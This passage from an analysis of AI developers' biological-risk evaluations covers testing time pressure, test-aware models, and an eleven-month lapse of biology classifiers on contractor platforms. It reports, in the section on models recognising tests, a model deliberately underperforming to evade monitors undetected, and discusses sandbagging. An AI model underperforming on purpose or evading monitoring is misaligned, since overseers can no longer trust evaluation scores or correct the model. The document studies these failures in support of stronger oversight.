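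These decisions are good evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always determine what a company does. They are weaker evidence about CB-2, because none of them required Anthropic to declare that a model had crossed its most dangerous biological threshold. Commercial pressure can also lead a company to overstate risk, since a model that seems powerful enough to be dangerous may attract investors and customers. A decision rule fixed in advance would protect against both biases.

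### Control over what gets tested and published

A company also chooses which models and uses to examine. In August, Anthropic revealed an unreleased model called Model 2, which it considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. It had not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2. Anthropic has no plans to release the model, so the public can't misuse it, but employees could, and so could anyone who stole it. MCNAIR expects internal use of powerful models to leave less and less time for slow expert exercises.

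Testers can be misled even when a company gives them access. ChatGPT agent apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it in 2025. It began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds instead of searching the web and running code at length, and its scores on two question sets fell below those of o3. SecureBio noticed because it was watching how the model worked. An automated test that recorded only right and wrong answers would have made the model look less capable. OpenAI disclosed the problem in its system card, but the affected scores were still a poor measure of what the model could do.

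Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 check the draft of its August Risk Report for anything misrepresented, left out or withheld without good reason. The model had access to the company's internal documents, messages and code, and the review took 24 minutes. The review found the draft candid overall but more reassuring in one place than the full record supported. Anthropic had also removed all mention of an incident, related to alignment rather than biology, that according to the review it could have described in general terms.

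Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. Publishing them is better than publishing nothing, and a model can search far more internal material than a visiting reviewer could. But Anthropic trained the model that did the review, chose what it could see and decided what to do with its findings. A model that is unreliable in the ways a Risk Report should reveal would also be an unreliable judge of that report.

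The companies' usual reason for secrecy, that detailed biological findings can themselves be dangerous, doesn't justify withholding the number of experts or the size of a computing budget.

### Time pressure

Outside testers have little time before a release. SecureBio had one week with GPT-5.5 and delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the launch. Four days would hardly have been enough to run a new trial if the report had raised doubts about the biology rating.

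Haste can also leave errors in the published results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly, according to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The mistake was unrelated to biological weapons, but a biology test could be misconfigured in the same way. Anthropic published the Risk Report even though it said that two of the criticisms in the review by Mythos 5 would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time.

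The companies have two reasonable replies. First, a precautionary rating reduces time pressure, because a developer that has already added the safeguards for High or CB-1 can release a model before settling whether the model needs them. Second, regular Risk Reports let Anthropic revise a rushed judgement. Both replies are weaker for an upper threshold, because the company releases the model without the extra protection, and a later correction comes after people have been using it, perhaps for months.

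### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave differently than in ordinary use, or underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in tests that pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without OpenAI's monitors detecting it.

OpenAI replies that it saw such evasion largely when it had instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that the model broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. This fairly distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. OpenAI also concluded that it needs ways to check a model other than reading its written reasoning. In a later note on its alignment tests, the company added that observing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

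If a model deliberately underperformed, the low scores that keep it below CB-2 or Critical would be unreliable. High scores would still justify safeguards, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks on a well-designed test. This is a further reason to demand more evidence before deciding that a model falls below those thresholds. The problem would grow as models approached the upper thresholds, where companies rely most on low scores.

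Evaluators can partly check whether a model held back by comparing its results on closely related tasks. If it did very well on harmless molecular biology but badly on a sensitive task that needs the same skills, the gap would need explaining. Uniformly modest results would be harder to interpret. There is no direct evidence that any of the models in these four decisions held back on a biology test.

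### Eleven months without biology classifiers

A company can correctly decide to add safeguards and still fail to run them everywhere its models are used. Anthropic deployed its first models with biology classifiers in May 2025, after the decision on Opus 4. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers to help train it.

Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 per person. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside suppliers had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many suppliers "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", The Next Web reported.

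The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so suspicious conversations never reached reviewers, which is why the problem could last so long. If only the blocking had failed, reviewers would probably have seen the model answering many dangerous requests in the logs.

The conversations themselves still existed, so Anthropic could go back over them. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that a person had sent during the period and flag harmful biology. The review produced these figures:

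| Step | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| Came from Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Came from deliberate red-teaming by others | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and 30 randomly chosen ones from red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

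That conclusion is probably right. If five people had sought serious help and Sonnet 5 had only a 50 percent chance of flagging each of them, it would have missed all five only 3 percent of the time. The review is weakest on red-teaming, because Anthropic thought that someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired as a red-teamer, and that person's dangerous questions would have looked like assigned work. If the 30 transcripts came from the group of 378 and all were innocent, as many as 34 of the 378 could still have been malicious at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Reading the other 348 would close this gap, the most obvious one in the review, and would take only about 87 hours at 15 minutes each.

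Anthropic wrote that the discovery of this gap pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It had already found a second problem on the same platforms. After an outside tip in April 2026, the company confirmed that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to several models. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the model's weights.

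The gap also invalidated part of an earlier judgement. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) came out while the classifiers were still off, and it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since changed its risk assessment for that period from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside reading of the August report, describes this as a quiet retroactive downgrade of the rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

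No test of the model could have revealed the mistake, because the mistake was not in the model. An outside reviewer who saw only the February report would probably have missed it, since the report did not mention the platforms. To find it, someone would have had to list every route to a Claude model and send a harmless trigger phrase through each one to see whether the classifier responded. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. By mid-August, according to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.
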